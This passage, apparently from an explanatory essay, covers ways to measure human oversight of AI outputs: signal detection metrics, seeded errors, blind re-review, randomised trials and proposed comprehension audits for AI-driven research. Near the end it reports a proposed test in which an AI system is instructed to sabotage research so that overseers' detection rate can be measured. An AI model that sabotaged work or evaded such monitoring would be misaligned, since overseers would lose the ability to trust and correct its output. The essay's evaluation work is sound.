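Offices A and B could both report an unreviewed share of 0% and an override rate of 2.78%. But A has good software and clerks who catch 90% of its errors, while B has poor software and clerks who catch only 20%.

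Among the claims that nobody overrode, 0.2% are wrong in office A and 8.4% in office B. Checking whether the overrides were justified, as reviewers did for the drug alerts in US primary care, would miss this difference. It would make B look slightly better, because about 65% of A's overrides were right and 68% of B's.

A change in the override rate is just as hard to interpret. If A's rate halved next year, its software might be making about 44 errors instead of 200, or it might still be making 200 while the clerks catch only 41 of them.

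### Ability and willingness to object

A clerk can fail to report an error because they can't tell it from a sound output, or because they want very strong evidence before they object. Psychologists can measure these two causes separately using signal detection theory, a method for studying judgements based on uncertain evidence. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. They define sensitivity as the ability to detect errors, and response bias as the tendency to report an error on given evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task.

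The standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) need only h and f:

**d′ = z(h) − z(f)**

**c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]**

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.3. A higher d′ means the clerks are better at telling errors from sound outputs, and a higher c means they are more reluctant to override. Office A's clerks have a d′ of 3.6 and a c of 0.5. Office B's have a d′ of 1.4 and a c of 1.6, so they are less able to spot errors and less willing to override.

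Telling B's clerks to be stricter would lower c but not change d′. If the evidence for sound and wrong outputs follows bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of the errors that way would mean also overriding about 44% of the sound outputs, or roughly 3,900 claims. Better information or training could raise d′.

Some reluctance to override is reasonable when errors are rare. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when to override. If missing an error is as harmful as overriding needlessly, A's clerks should override only when the evidence is at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a sound one. If missing an error is 49 times as harmful, they should override as soon as the evidence is more likely to come from a wrong output than from a sound one.

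People become more reluctant to report errors as errors get rarer. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, but their ability to detect them did not reliably change. The average drop in willingness may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report larger drops.

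The shift was also larger when people got feedback after every trial, probably because most of that feedback confirmed there was nothing to find. This complicates the case for giving clerks quick feedback, because they might learn not to challenge the software if they hear 98 times in 100 that it was right.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness. The office must choose one before the test, because the same decisions could give a clerk a high h by one standard and a low h by another.

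### Seeded errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways to check whether an organisation meets the oversight rules in the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained. An empirical test measures whether overseers detect bad outputs and correctly override them. Such tests take money and expertise, and their results may not carry over to another workplace, so they suggest adding them where a checklist leaves doubt. The European Data Protection Supervisor defines effective oversight as involvement that has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and a checklist can't establish that impact.

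The most direct way to measure h is to seed the claims with known errors, without telling the reviewers in advance, and count how many they catch. If A's clerks caught 90 of 100 seeded errors, their true hit rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 82% and 95%. If B's caught 19 of 100, theirs would probably be between 12% and 28%. A hundred seeded claims would therefore be enough to tell the two offices apart.

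Airports already test whether baggage screeners notice weapons. Their software adds stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the images of some passengers' bags, a practice called threat image projection. When the screener reports the weapon, the software reveals that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

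Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% for projected threat images at one European airport. They had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. By their ratings, 34% were unrealistic, either because the picture fitted badly or because no terrorist would hide a weapon that way. One example was a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had projected it onto a bag.

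Unrealistic images should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real weapons screeners would find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but the high miss rate is a reason not to treat 88% as the hit rate for real threats. The projected images are better for comparing screeners, since screeners who find more of them also do better on a certification test.

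Seeded errors can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched a screen for letters that rarely appeared, and the researchers added trials that always contained a target. Detection of the real targets rose in all four experiments. In the last one, students looked for a T or an O, and one of the two letters made up 80% of the added targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could easily be chance.

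If an office seeds only claims matched with the wrong tax file, its clerks may get better at spotting those but no better at spotting forged payslips. Because of this improvement, the h an office measures may also apply only while it keeps seeding errors.

Other evidence on the benefit is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with those that had not. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Inserting known cases might therefore help a clinic that already uses two readers measure its hit rate without improving it.

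Seeded errors can also test whether the override takes effect. If an office seeds a wrongful refusal for a fictional claimant and a clerk rejects it, the office can check whether the software sent the refusal letter anyway.

### Tests on real cases

Seeded errors include only mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, an office can have a second clerk decide a random sample of claims from the original records, without seeing the software's proposal or the first clerk's decision. A second clerk who saw the proposal might be misled by it in the same way as the first.

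If each office did this for 300 claims that its clerks had accepted, B would expect to find about 25 errors and A fewer than one. Each office could then estimate its total errors by adding the ones its clerks had caught, and calculate h.

Second reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly rejected 3% of sound decisions, A would find about nine apparent errors in its 300 claims, nearly all of them false. A third person therefore has to settle the disagreements. The method is slow, because each sampled claim takes as long as it would without software.

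A different test, randomly assigning claims to review or no review, measures how much review improves the final decisions. Needless overrides reduce the measured improvement. After review, A would have 118 wrong decisions (20 escaped errors and 98 new ones) instead of 200, and B would have 902 instead of 1,000. The net reduction is slightly larger at B (98 versus 82), but B would still have far more wrong decisions.

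Random assignment would also have answered the question about Michigan's fraud findings, where the agency chose which cases went to investigators. An office that reviews everything would have to leave some claims unreviewed, which is hard to defend if a wrongful refusal could leave someone without money. An office that reviews only a tenth of its claims can pick that tenth by lottery without reducing the number it reviews. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in B, researchers would need about 14,000 claims in each group and would have to know the correct decision on every one.

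Chan and colleagues propose a similar experiment for AI research, which would compare teams of people and AI with AI systems working alone. If the teams do better and their human members mainly oversee the AI's work, oversight is still improving the results. The size of the benefit would depend on how skilled the people were.

Their Metric 9 uses a company's ordinary records instead. For randomly selected outputs, such as pull requests and data analyses, the company records whether a person reviewed them, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped. It also records any defects, how serious they were, and whether someone found them during review, before the output went into use, or afterwards. For each level of review, it then reports the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

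Metric 9 could make careful review look bad because careful reviewers find more defects and because companies may review their riskiest work most closely. Recording when each defect was found helps with the first problem. If reviewers of 1,000 pull requests found 60 defects and users later found 15, review caught 80% of the known defects. But if another 45 remain undiscovered, review caught only 50% of all defects.

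Chan and colleagues add that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and that "review" may mean anything from a glance to a detailed audit, depending on the company. Existing checks may also be better at finding human errors than AI ones. A company could avoid the problem with risky work by assigning the level of review at random, at least where a lighter review is acceptable.

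### Comprehension audits

These tests measure whether people catch errors. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits for companies that use AI to do AI research. The audits would test whether people understand the work well enough to look for errors.

An audit examines one contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A single contribution could include many pull requests or hundreds of agent runs. Independent auditors study the records, then call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short notice. As in an oral exam, the contributors explain what they made, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

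At least one person must be able to answer the auditors' questions about each important aspect of the work. The contributors need a thorough understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the process they followed, and good familiarity with the results. They don't have to explain why the AI model behaves as it does, since often nobody can. The auditors judge what people understood when they approved the work, not what they learned to prepare for the meeting.

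There are three grades. A pass has no consequences. A conditional pass, for gaps in less critical areas, sets a deadline for fixing them. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its permission to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Contributors can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in force during the appeal.

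Auditors would examine only a sample of contributions. If a share p of all contributions would fail and the auditors pick n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If 10% of overrides would fail, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, because the chance of finding none is 0.9 to the power of 22, or about 0.1. Reaching a 90% chance takes 45 audits if 5% would fail, and nine if 25% would.

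Finding one failure shows that a problem exists but not how common it is. One failure in 22 audits would be consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.1% and 23%. That range assumes failures are independent, but one overworked team could account for most of them. Auditors may also choose contributions that look risky, which should find more failures, but they can't use those audits to estimate the overall rate.

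Nobody has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and staff about 150. They acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audit couldn't detect that they didn't. They could check which by including a few volunteers who had read only an AI's summary of a contribution and seeing whether the auditors failed them.

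People could cram for the meeting, so Bodkin and colleagues rely on the short notice and follow-up questions to prevent this. Auditors may also be lenient with a company that pays them or controls their access. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues propose is to make outside audits mandatory and not let the company choose its auditor.

The audits could also turn staff into scapegoats for a company that gives them too much to review. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the team would share responsibility, and that a failure must not affect anyone's performance review. That may be hard to enforce, because colleagues will know whose project held up a release.

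Some researchers would rather leave the checking to AI, but Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review can't replace human understanding unless it is proven adequate. Their reply is more convincing for decisions about what to build than for routine commands, because Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did.

The last objection is that competition will push companies to weaken the audits. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection would be external rules that bind every company.

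Even a company that passes every audit wouldn't know its h. An engineer who understands a system thoroughly may still approve a faulty change to it at the end of a long day.

### How tests can mislead or cause harm

Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded errors, as some screeners do with projected weapons. Suppose clerks recognise a third of the seeded claims, perhaps because the case numbers look odd, and catch all of those plus 40% of the rest. The office will then measure an h of 60% when the true figure is 40%. It can make seeded errors harder to recognise by copying real past errors into ordinary-looking claims.

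The result also depends on the mix of errors. In the earlier example where people stopped 90% of obvious errors and 10% of subtle ones, they stopped 38% overall. A test with equal numbers of both would give 50%, so it's better to report h separately for each kind.

Targets can encourage needless overrides, because a clerk whose bonus depends only on h can earn it by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and penalising people who change them. In a benefits office, these could be unusual claims that the software decided correctly.

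A target for the override rate is worse. If A's managers required a 5% rate, its clerks would have to make 500 overrides. The software made only 200 errors, so at least 300 of the overrides would be needless.

Seeded errors can also affect real cases. A projected gun exists only on the screen, but a fake refusal could reach a real claimant if a clerk misses it, and a bug planted in a pull request could end up in the product. The office should use fictional claimants where it can, keep a list of every seeded error and have the software block each one after the clerk decides.

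Chan and colleagues propose another test with the same problem. A company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and measures how often its oversight systems detect the sabotage. They would run the test in an isolated copy of the company's systems to prevent harm, but this makes it less realistic and might change how the AI behaves.

### What to publish beside the unreviewed share

An organisation that publishes an unreviewed share should publish these figures for the same period and unit:

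| Figure | Reason to publish it |
|---|---|
| Override rate | Readers can put it into the formula with the next three figures and check that they agree |
| The AI's error rate before review (e) | The same override rate can come from good software or bad |
| Share of errors caught (h), by kind of error, with the number of test cases | A high average can hide a kind of error that reviewers almost never catch |
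| Share of sound outputs wrongly overridden (f) | Reviewers can raise h by rejecting more of everything |
| Escaped errors per 1,000 actions, from a blind random sample, with reviewed and unreviewed actions separate | These errors still affect people, and h says nothing about actions that nobody reviewed |
| Share of test overrides that took effect, and how long they took | Catching an error doesn't help if the action goes ahead anyway |
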